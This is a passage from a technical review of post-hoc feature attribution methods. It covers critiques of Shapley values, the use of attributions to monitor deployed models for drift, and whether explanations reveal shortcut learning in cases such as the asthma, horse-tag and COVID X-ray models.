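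Leonelli (2026) argues more broadly in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that two nearly identical cases with the same prediction can receive very different explanations, and that better methods cannot fix this because it comes from approximating a complex function with a simpler one. The paper offers no new data, and its argument fits LIME better than exact Shapley values for trees, which involve no simpler model. Some instability also reflects the model accurately, since two similar applicants may reach the same score through different branches of a tree, in which case their explanations should differ.

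### A zero for the feature that matters

If a feature has an attribution of zero, a user may conclude that it made no difference. Huang and Marques-Silva attacked this inference in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
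|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1, 1). When the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is, so the output can change only if the first feature changes. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 when only the first feature is known, 1.25 when only the second is known, and 1 when both are known. The first feature adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and −0.25 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. The second feature adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, so its value is 0.25. The features are independent, so the interventional and conditional versions of the Shapley value are the same.

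To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, ignoring signs, for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value. These percentages overstate the risk to any one user, because each function has 16 possible inputs and a function counts if the problem occurs for just one. Across all the inputs, the same problems occurred about 10% and 0.16% of the time. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained credit model, but Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025),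 in *The Explanation Game*, show that the problem can arise in models with continuous outputs.

Zero can be defended as the right value for what Shapley values measure, because learning the first feature raises the expected output in one order and lowers it in the other, and the two effects cancel. The critics want a different number, one that shows whether a feature can change this prediction. But Marques-Silva and Huang quote earlier advocates of Shapley values who promised that the attributions would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output, and the example refutes that promise. The underlying theory also contained an error. Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values have the three properties they set out, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that this claim is false as they stated it and corrects it.

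The critics, Marques-Silva and colleagues, have since proposed keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the average output v(S) with a simpler value, which is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example above, the first feature now gets 1 and the second gets 0. Their tool, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases, so it can miss exceptions outside the sample. On ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, its rankings of the top features were essentially uncorrelated with SHAP's.

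The drawback of the new scores in the loan example is that they no longer show the applicant how much each feature counted. No two of her values guarantee a refusal, because a good enough value for the third would always have got her the loan. Only all three together guarantee it, so each feature gets a score of one third. These equal scores correctly show that a change in any one of the three could have changed the decision.

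Researchers still disagree sharply about Shapley values. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5. They gave exact Shapley values a 5 both for including only features that influence the output and for leaving out only features that don't. They gave LIME a 2 on both criteria and a 1 for stability. The scores are their judgements based on the literature, made by revising initial estimates from ChatGPT. The top scores for Shapley values are hard to reconcile with the two-feature example. However, Sovrano and colleagues say the scores are meaningful only as comparisons between the ten methods, and a method can be more faithful than LIME and still fail in particular cases.

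### Predicting the effect of a change

Hand-built examples don't show whether attributions mislead people about ordinary trained models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question with a theorem and experiments. The user in the paper wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature changed slightly from its current value. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

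The theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up as in Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, with the average output over the baseline as the starting value.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both. To see why this causes trouble, suppose half of the lender's background applicants have an income of 20 and half have 60. Under the original formula, income contributes 2 points to the score at 20, 3 at 30 and 6 at 60. The refused applicant's income is 30, so its attribution is 3 minus the average of 2 and 6, or −1.0. In a second model, income's contribution is 2 at 20, rises to 3.5 at 25, falls to 2.5 at 35, and then climbs to 6 at 60. It is still 3 at 30, so the attribution is still −1.0,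 but a small pay rise would now lower her score instead of raising it.

The reverse can also happen. If the second model's contribution at 60 were 8 instead of 6, the attribution would be −2.0, even though the model would behave the same near her own income. The attribution compares her with people whose incomes are far from hers, but she is asking what would happen at incomes close to her own.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model in the family of possible models has both. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the family must include functions made of a few straight pieces, as the family of ordinary neural networks does. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attributions whether the score rises or falls with income. Under these conditions,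 the rule's lowest success rate on models where the score rises and its lowest on models where the score falls can't add up to more than 1. A coin flip already achieves that total, with 0.5 on each.

Training may rarely produce models as awkward as this worst case. If the model is linear, the problem disappears. The applicant's income is 10 below the average, so dividing her attribution of −1.0 by −10 gives the true slope of 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every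 feature to its average, but both were often close to guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

People use Shapley values to predict the effect of a change, although defenders can also fairly say that the values were never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The theorem doesn't show that any attribution is miscalculated.

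Their alternative is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near a given case, the user tries n random values of it within a distance δ and sees whether the output moves. This never raises a false alarm. If the feature can shift the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L per unit, the chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Many questions need far fewer. The lender needs only one query to find out whether a particular income would have been enough for the refused applicant.

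## Detecting changes in a deployed model through its explanations

Deployers can also use attributions to monitor a model. They can save the attributions for thousands of cases and compare this month's with those from when they tested the model. A large difference suggests that something has changed, perhaps the people who apply or the software that passes their data to the model.

### Outcomes that arrive late

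The lender's formula stays the same after deployment while its applicants and the economy change. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. If applicants start to have higher debts, the inputs have drifted, which statisticians call covariate shift. If a recession makes applicants default more often than earlier applicants with identical forms did, the relation between inputs and outcomes has drifted, which is called concept shift.

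A lender could detect a loss of accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happened, but it may wait a year or more to find out who defaults, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring before a model's predictions reach users from monitoring after outcomes are known. At the earlier stage, deployers often cannot calculate a model's accuracy or compare its error rates for different groups, so they look for warning signs in the data they already have.

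### Inputs, scores and attributions

The simplest warning sign is a change in the inputs. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts a feature's values into bands and compares the share of cases in each band:

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the share of old cases in band i, and q_i is the share of new ones. If the share of applicants with incomes under 30 rises from 30% to 50%, the index for the two bands (under 30, and 30 or more) is 0.17. With no change it would be zero. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) uses this index in one of several alarms for a system that forecasts retail sales.

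A large model may have hundreds of inputs, and some of them change all the time without affecting any decision, so monitoring the inputs can raise false alarms. Monitoring the scores avoids these, but changes in different inputs can cancel out in a score. Suppose the lender's new applicants have an average income of 50 instead of 40 and average debts of 13 instead of 8, with the same four years in the job. Their average score is 5.0 − 2.6 + 1.2 = 3.6, the same as before. But the average attribution, measured against the old average applicant, has gone from 0 to +1.0 for income and from 0 to −1.0 for debt.

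| Change | Inputs | Scores | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes and debts rise, with cancelling effects | Change | Same average | Change |
| Applicants have more children, which the formula ignores | Change | Same | Same |
| Incomes fall | Change | Change | Change |
| Applicants with the same forms default more often | Same | Same | Same |

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proves that two cases with different scores must have different attributions, because Shapley values add up to the score. So whenever the distribution of scores changes, the attributions change too. If the lender keeps the same model and background data, the attributions can change only when the inputs do. The advantage of monitoring attributions rather than inputs is that attributions leave out changes that don't affect the model's output. Conditional attributions partly lose this advantage,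 since they can assign credit to features the model doesn't use.

Attributions can also make some changes easier to find. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict the product of two features, each with an average of zero. The features were independent in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, but each feature's distribution stayed the same. Tests on 50,000 cases from each dataset showed no significant change in either feature (p = 0.33 and 0.60) but a significant change in both attributions (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

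This happens because each feature's attribution is half the product of the two features. The average product rises from 0 to 0.2, so the average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. The average prediction rises too, so monitoring the predictions would also have detected this change. The tiny p-values are a poor measure of the change's size, because with 50,000 cases even a small difference is statistically significant.

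### Attributing the model's errors over time

Once outcomes are known, a deployer can calculate the model's average error. But the deployer can't tell from a rise in the average what caused it, and a fault that affects few cases may hardly raise it. Lundberg and colleagues apply Shapley values to the error instead of the prediction. In the Shapley formula, v(S) becomes the average loss, such as the squared error, when the features in S have their actual values and the rest come from background records. A feature's attribution is negative if the feature made the prediction more accurate and positive if it made it less accurate.

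Suppose a hospital's model uses only the room to predict how long an operation will take. It predicts 60 minutes for room 6 and 140 for room 13, and half of the hospital's past operations took place in each. For a 60-minute operation in room 6, the squared error is 0 when the model receives the right room. When the room comes from a random past record, the squared error is 0 half the time and 80² = 6,400 the other half, which averages 3,200. The room's attribution is the difference, 0 − 3,200 = −3,200. Then a software update swaps the two room numbers. For a 140-minute operation in room 13, the model now receives room 6, so the squared error is 6,400. The average for a random room is still 3,200, so the attribution is 6,400 − 3,200 = +3,200.

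Lundberg and colleagues tried this on records of 147,000 procedures at two hospitals, with 2,185 features. They trained boosted trees on the first year of data to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, and treated the next three years as a deployment. They compared each case with 200 background records, because the version of TreeSHAP based on training counts doesn't work for the squared error, which is not a sum over trees.

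The researchers deliberately introduced a fault by swapping the labels of rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. The fault was not apparent in the average error, because only a small fraction of procedures took place in those rooms. But the loss attributed to room 6, plotted over time, went from negative to positive at the swap.

The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the error attributed to general anaesthesia rose sharply. A configuration fault at one hospital had broken a link between two parts of the record system, which left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures. The other problem developed slowly. The feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a treatment for an irregular heartbeat, improved the predictions at first but made them worse by the end, because new catheters and specialised staff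 had made the procedure quicker.

The ablation problem was concept shift. The records were correct, but the same entry now meant a shorter procedure. Attributions of the predictions would not have shown this, since the same inputs still produced the same prediction. Lundberg and colleagues could find it because a hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends. A lender would have to wait for its borrowers to repay or default. The plots could then help it find the cause, but it would already have made many of the bad loans. Watching every plot also leads to false alarms. If chance alone sets off an alarm for 1% of features, a model with 2,185 features will have about 22 false alarms at every check.

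### Comparing rankings of features

Some commercial monitoring works without outcomes and compares only the order of the features. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* documents the method in SageMaker Clarify, a tool from Amazon's cloud business. The tool ranks the features by their overall attribution in the training data, ranks them again in live data, and computes a score called normalized discounted cumulative gain:

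NDCG = [ Σ a(f′_i) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(f_i) / log₂(i + 1) ]

Here f_i is the feature in position i of the training ranking, f′_i is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a(f) is the attribution of feature f in the training data. Dividing by the logarithm gives the top positions more weight. The score is 1 if the order hasn't changed, and the tool raises an alert if the score falls below 0.90.

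Suppose income, debt and years in the job have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the lender's training data, and the order is reversed in live data. The numerator is 0.2/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.5/2 = 0.639, and the denominator is 0.5/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.789. The score is 0.81, so the lender gets an alert. If only income and debt swap places, the score is 0.906 and the lender gets no alert, even though debt is now the most important feature.

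The live attributions affect the NDCG only through their order. If income's importance rose to 0.9 and the other two features' fell to 0.06 and 0.04, the model's output would depend almost entirely on income, but the NDCG would still be 1.

AWS closed the service that runs these checks, SageMaker Model Monitor, to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source replacements and says they also support attribution monitoring. But attributions are not the stated focus of any of the seven ready-made solutions it lists. The solutions for tabular models measure changes in the inputs, with statistics such as the population stability index, and calculate accuracy when outcomes become available. The closure is weak evidence about the value of attribution alerts, because AWS gives no reason for it and the service also monitored inputs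 and accuracy. As a compromise between monitoring attributions and monitoring all inputs, IBM's *feature drift metric* measures changes only in the values of important features.

### Telling old attributions from new

Mougan and colleagues keep all the attributions instead of reducing thousands of them to a short ranking, and train a second model, a classifier, to tell old ones from new ones. They calculate attributions for held-out cases from the original data, which they label 0, and for new cases, which they label 1. They train the classifier on some of these cases to predict the label from the attributions alone, and test it on the rest.

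If the classifier's AUC is close to 0.5, it does no better than chance at distinguishing the old attributions from the new ones. A higher AUC indicates an explanation shift, meaning that the distribution of attributions differs between old and new data. Mougan and colleagues use a linear classifier, whose coefficients show which features' attributions have changed.

One example is the model f = x1 + x2. In the old data, x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The distribution of the model's outputs stays the same, but the range of the attribution for x1, which is x1 − 0.5, shifts from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5. A classifier can therefore use the attributions to separate the old cases from the new ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

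The NDCG score would not detect this change, because x1 and x2 are equally important in the training data and either order gives a score of 1. But a check on the inputs would find it easily, so the example shows an advantage over monitoring outputs but not over monitoring inputs.

Mougan and colleagues also tested the detector on real data. They trained boosted trees on 2014 census records from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied the detector to 2018 records from California, the other states and Puerto Rico. Its AUC was lowest for California, where only the year had changed, and highest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This order is plausible, but it shows only that the detector can tell populations apart, not whether the model made more mistakes in Puerto Rico.

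Mougan Navarro's thesis uses the same kind of test to look for unequal treatment. It trains the classifier to distinguish one social group's attributions from another's, instead of old attributions from new ones.

### Explaining a change in the average prediction

A lender may know that its approval rate has risen and want to know why. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), from the bank JPMorgan Chase, divides a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the make-up of the population. The method uses proportions within subgroups, such as the share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000, and takes them from the branches of a decision tree.

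Suppose a small tree gives unemployed applicants a score of 0.2, employed applicants with incomes under 50 a score of 0.4, and other employed applicants 0.9. Last year 80% of applicants were employed, and half of those had incomes under 50. This year 90% are employed, and 30% of those have incomes under 50. The average score for each combination of old and new proportions is:

| Share employed | Share of employed with incomes under 50 | Average score |
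|---|---|---|
| 80% (old) | 50% (old) | 0.560 |
| 90% (new) | 50% (old) | 0.605 |
| 80% (old) | 30% (new) | 0.640 |
| 90% (new) | 30% (new) | 0.695 |

The change in employment adds 0.045 if it comes before the change in incomes and 0.055 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.05. The change in incomes adds 0.08 or 0.09, so its value is 0.085. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.135.

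Proportions within subgroups suit this calculation because each can change while the others stay fixed. By contrast, if the share of all applicants who are employed and earn under 50 rises, the combined share of the other groups must fall, and that fall can be divided among them in many ways.

Bewley and colleagues illustrate the method with a tree that uses three yes-or-no features and whose average prediction rises by 0.26. The tree splits on x1, then on x2 if x1 is true and on x3 if x1 is false. The share of cases with x1 true has fallen, which on its own would have raised the average by more than 0.26. But x3 has become more common among cases where x1 is false, which lowers the average. Among cases where x1 is true, the share with x2 true hasn't changed, so the contribution of x2 is zero.

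In a model with many trees, the proportions from one tree usually can't explain the whole change. ShapShift repeats the calculation for each tree, adding a term for the part left unexplained, and reports the result for the tree that leaves the least unexplained. Bewley and colleagues tested a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether a breast mass is malignant. Its predicted rate of malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those reported in that month. The best tree left 0.4% of this fall unexplained, and the worst left 31.2%. For neural networks, ShapShift fits a surrogate tree. Across 250 comparisons between states and years in US census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model.

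Even a nearly complete explanation may not be the only good one. Another tree in the same forest might divide the change among different subgroups and explain almost as much of it. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that each factor's value depends on which other factors are included, and that a surrogate tree may include features that the network doesn't use. The method also explains only the average prediction, so a lender can't use it to judge whether the additional loans are good ones.

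Alam and colleagues also use attributions to diagnose a change after other detectors have found it. They compare each feature's average SHAP value before and after the change, and treat a large increase as a sign that the feature is causing errors. But their SHAP values explain the forecast, so an increase means only that the feature now raises the forecast more, which could make the forecast more or less accurate. Attributions of the loss would show directly which features contribute to the errors, and a retailer could calculate them because it learns its sales every day. In a test on Walmart sales data with simulated drift, their system detected 97.8% of the drift events, in 4.2 days on average, but these figures don't measure whether the diagnoses were correct.

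### Stable top features and rising errors

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, give the strongest warning against relying on attributions for monitoring. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the COMPAS data and then distorted the age and race columns of the test data. The table shows accuracy and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders flagged as likely to reoffend.

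| Group | Drift | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | None | 37.84% | 63.93% |
| Protected | Low | 44.50% | 63.06% |
| Protected | High | 70.39% | 59.78% |
| Privileged | None | 10.17% | 67.98% |
| Privileged | Low | 13.23% | 67.70% |
| Privileged | High | 36.17% | 63.63% |

With high drift, the gap between the groups' false positive rates grew from 27.7 to 34.2 percentage points, although the privileged group's rate rose more in relative terms. It more than tripled, while the other group's rate less than doubled. The leading features by TreeSHAP stayed the same, and age was not in the top five before or after the drift. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP values would have approved a model that had become discriminatory.

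Mougan and colleagues found attributions to be a sensitive signal, but they compared whole distributions of attributions, while Zafar and colleagues mainly checked which features ranked highest and in what order. In a test on consumer spending data, Zafar and colleagues also found that the average attributions of the top five features had stayed the same, but the model's AUC had not fallen in that test either.

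The attributions in the COMPAS test must have changed. In the protected group, the false positive rate rose by 32.6 points but accuracy fell by only 4.2, which is possible only if the model also flagged many more of the people who did reoffend. If about half of the group did not reoffend, the share of the group that the model flagged rose by about 28 points. The scores must have shifted to produce that many more flags, and attributions measured against a fixed background shift whenever the scores do. Counting the people flagged would also have revealed a problem, without any data on outcomes or any explanations.

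The narrow comparison is a likelier reason the top features stayed stable than the one Zafar and colleagues give. They think the stability comes from TreeSHAP explaining each case by altering data around it, but that is how LIME works. TreeSHAP calculates its explanations from the model's own trees.

In their tests on other data, changes in the top features corresponded only loosely to changes in accuracy. On synthetic data with normally distributed noise, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.846 while its top five features stayed in the same order. With a different kind of noise, the AUC fell less, to 0.908, but one of the top five features dropped out. On US crime data, the AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.811 and the top three features changed almost completely.

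In the only test that used natural drift, Zafar and colleagues trained models on US consumer spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.845, and its top five features kept their order. A boosted model's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.829, and one of its top five features changed.

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several signals and auditing the model if any one of them crosses a threshold. The signals include changes in the top features of TreeSHAP and of a surrogate tree, a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's own confidence. This combined alarm went off in all 22 tests, but every test involved drift, so an alarm that was always on would have scored just as well. The alarm went off even in a test where noise in the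 spending data left the random forest's AUC at 0.870. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested for false alarms. Combining signals makes false alarms more likely. If four independent signals each go off by mistake 5% of the time, there would be at least one false alarm in 19% of checks.

### Losses of accuracy that only outcomes reveal

Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence comes closest to measuring accuracy without outcomes, but it fails under concept shift. If a model gives each of 100 borrowers a 10% risk of default, the estimate is based on ten defaults. If a recession raises the true number to 20, the borrowers' application forms and predicted risks may not change, and the estimate will still be based on ten defaults.

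Every other signal that doesn't use outcomes has the same weakness. The lender could receive identical applications in two years, yet see 5% of approved borrowers default in one year and 15% in the other. The scores, the attributions and the model's confidence would be the same in both years, because the lender calculates them from the same inputs with the same model. An alarm based on them would therefore go off in both years or in neither. Mougan and colleagues accept this limit and cite several theorems to the same effect. They say a deployer can reliably predict a loss of accuracy only under specific assumptions, such as that no concept shift has occurred.

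The detector can also raise an alarm when the model is still accurate. In the example where x1 and x2 swap ranges, the outcome was x1 + x2 plus random noise. If this still holds in the new data, the model is as accurate as before, even though the detector's AUC is 1. A lender that gets this result knows that its applicants have changed, but it has to wait for repayments to find out whether its model is still accurate.

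Comparing new attributions with old ones also can't reveal a fault the model has had since training, because the old attributions reflect the same fault.

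## Finding out that a model relies on the wrong signal

A fault that dates from training is often a shortcut, a signal that predicts the answer in the training data but not for the right reason. Suppose the lender gets its records of defaulters from a debt collector that leaves "years in job" blank, and the lender's software reads each blank as zero. The records of people who repaid come from the lender's own files, which give the true number. A model trained on both could learn that zero years means default. It would then refuse people who had just started a job, and it would have learned little else about who repays.

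### Why ordinary test data hide a shortcut

Developers usually test a model on records they set aside at random before training. The lender's test records would come from the same two sources, so the rule about zeros would work on them too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position to tell them apart. On test pictures with the same layout, all three rules give the right answers. When the shapes were moved to other positions, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to rely on position.

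*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that developers also use data with the same misleading patterns to choose between models, so a model without the shortcut has no advantage. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language.) According to the research reviewed in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), scale does not solve the problem either.

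### Asthma, a source tag and X-ray markers

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home.

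The project's researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to correct this, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. So they chose logistic regression, a readable linear model, even though its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix that by changing one coefficient.

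Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients to train a readable model that adds up one curve per feature and the joint effects of a few pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. People found these patterns by reading the model itself, without post-hoc explanations, and knew enough medicine to recognize the rules as absurd. Whether the asthma signal is wrong also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model suits an insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care.

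In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used post-hoc explanations to show that an image classifier relied on the wrong signal. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from a model's output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. For an older type of classifier that was good at recognising horses, the largest shares were often in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident in its prediction of a horse, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. A neural network that also scored well on these photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag had almost no effect on its predictions.

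The third case concerns models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the way other researchers had. Their 112,120 negative X-rays came from one US hospital, while the 408 positive ones came from scientific papers and websites. A model could therefore do well just by telling the two collections apart. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.992 on held-out images from the same collections but only 0.76 on images from Valencia in Spain. The model had lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Models trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the original collections.

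The drops in performance showed that something was wrong but not what. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps using a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters marking the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two collections. To check whether the model relied on these markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to about even odds. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

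### Shortcuts planted by researchers

Published successes don't show how often explanations fail, because a shortcut nobody notices doesn't get into a paper. Researchers can measure failures by planting a shortcut themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Attribution maps put a lot of weight on the background.

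They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models that recognise dog breeds. The testers saw the images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each model for sale. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most testers said that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. The testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong, a sign that is absent when a model relies on a shortcut that still works.

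The background in that experiment was easy to see. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know which signal to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern, or a slight background blur. They tested attributions, a concept method called TCAV, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

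With TCAV, the user first chooses a concept, such as "hospital tag", and collects images with and without it. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal activations, and the direction v that leads from one set to the other stands for the concept. The score for a class is

TCAV = share of the class's images for which ∇h(x) · v > 0

where h is the class's output as a function of the activations. A score of 0.9 means that, for 90% of the images, a small step towards the concept would raise the output for that class.

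When the testers knew the signal, attributions and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes, but both were worse at detecting the blur. Attributions also produced false alarms. The table shows how closely the maps for images with a tag matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
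|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With dogs, the maps marked the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and plain gradients marked an ignored tag more strongly than a used one. This may be because a tag stands out. *Feature salience* (2026), which reports experiments with watermarks and the lightness of images, attributes explanations to how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

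To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps for images without it. For every method except guided backpropagation, the maps' similarity was a fairly weak 0.32 to 0.42, so the shortcut changed the maps. But a developer has only one model and can't know what its maps would look like without the shortcut. With TCAV, the rankings of ordinary concepts didn't differ significantly between the models.

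They then repeated the rating task with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
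| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated the shortcut model 3 instead of 4, so the explanations created some doubt. But only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the model.

### Confirming a suspicion and finding one

Adebayo and colleagues recommend that a developer who suspects a visible signal compute attributions for the class associated with it, using images that contain the signal. But anyone who can name the signal can also test for it without an explanation. To establish which models relied on a signal, the researchers added it to images that the model had put in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. This test also works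 for the blur, which the attributions did not reveal.

Explanations would therefore be most useful for suggesting what to test, but they did worst at this in these experiments. The lender's shortcut shows one reason. If the model refuses someone who has just started a job, an attribution will show that "years in job" lowered his score a lot. That looks sensible, so a loan officer has no reason to investigate. Someone who already suspected the zeros could change the 0 on the applicant's form to 1 and see the score jump.

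*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the signal is unknown, and this method can compare explanations of every type. The paper concludes, less pessimistically than Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may be effective.

### Searching for patterns across many explanations

A person who looks at a few heatmaps may easily miss a shortcut. Joseph Janizek, one of the X-ray researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that problems "only become clear once you look at many images". Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated this search with a method, SpRAy, that computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups heatmaps with similar patterns, so a person only has to inspect the groups. For the horse classifier, it found four groups: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in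 upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones.

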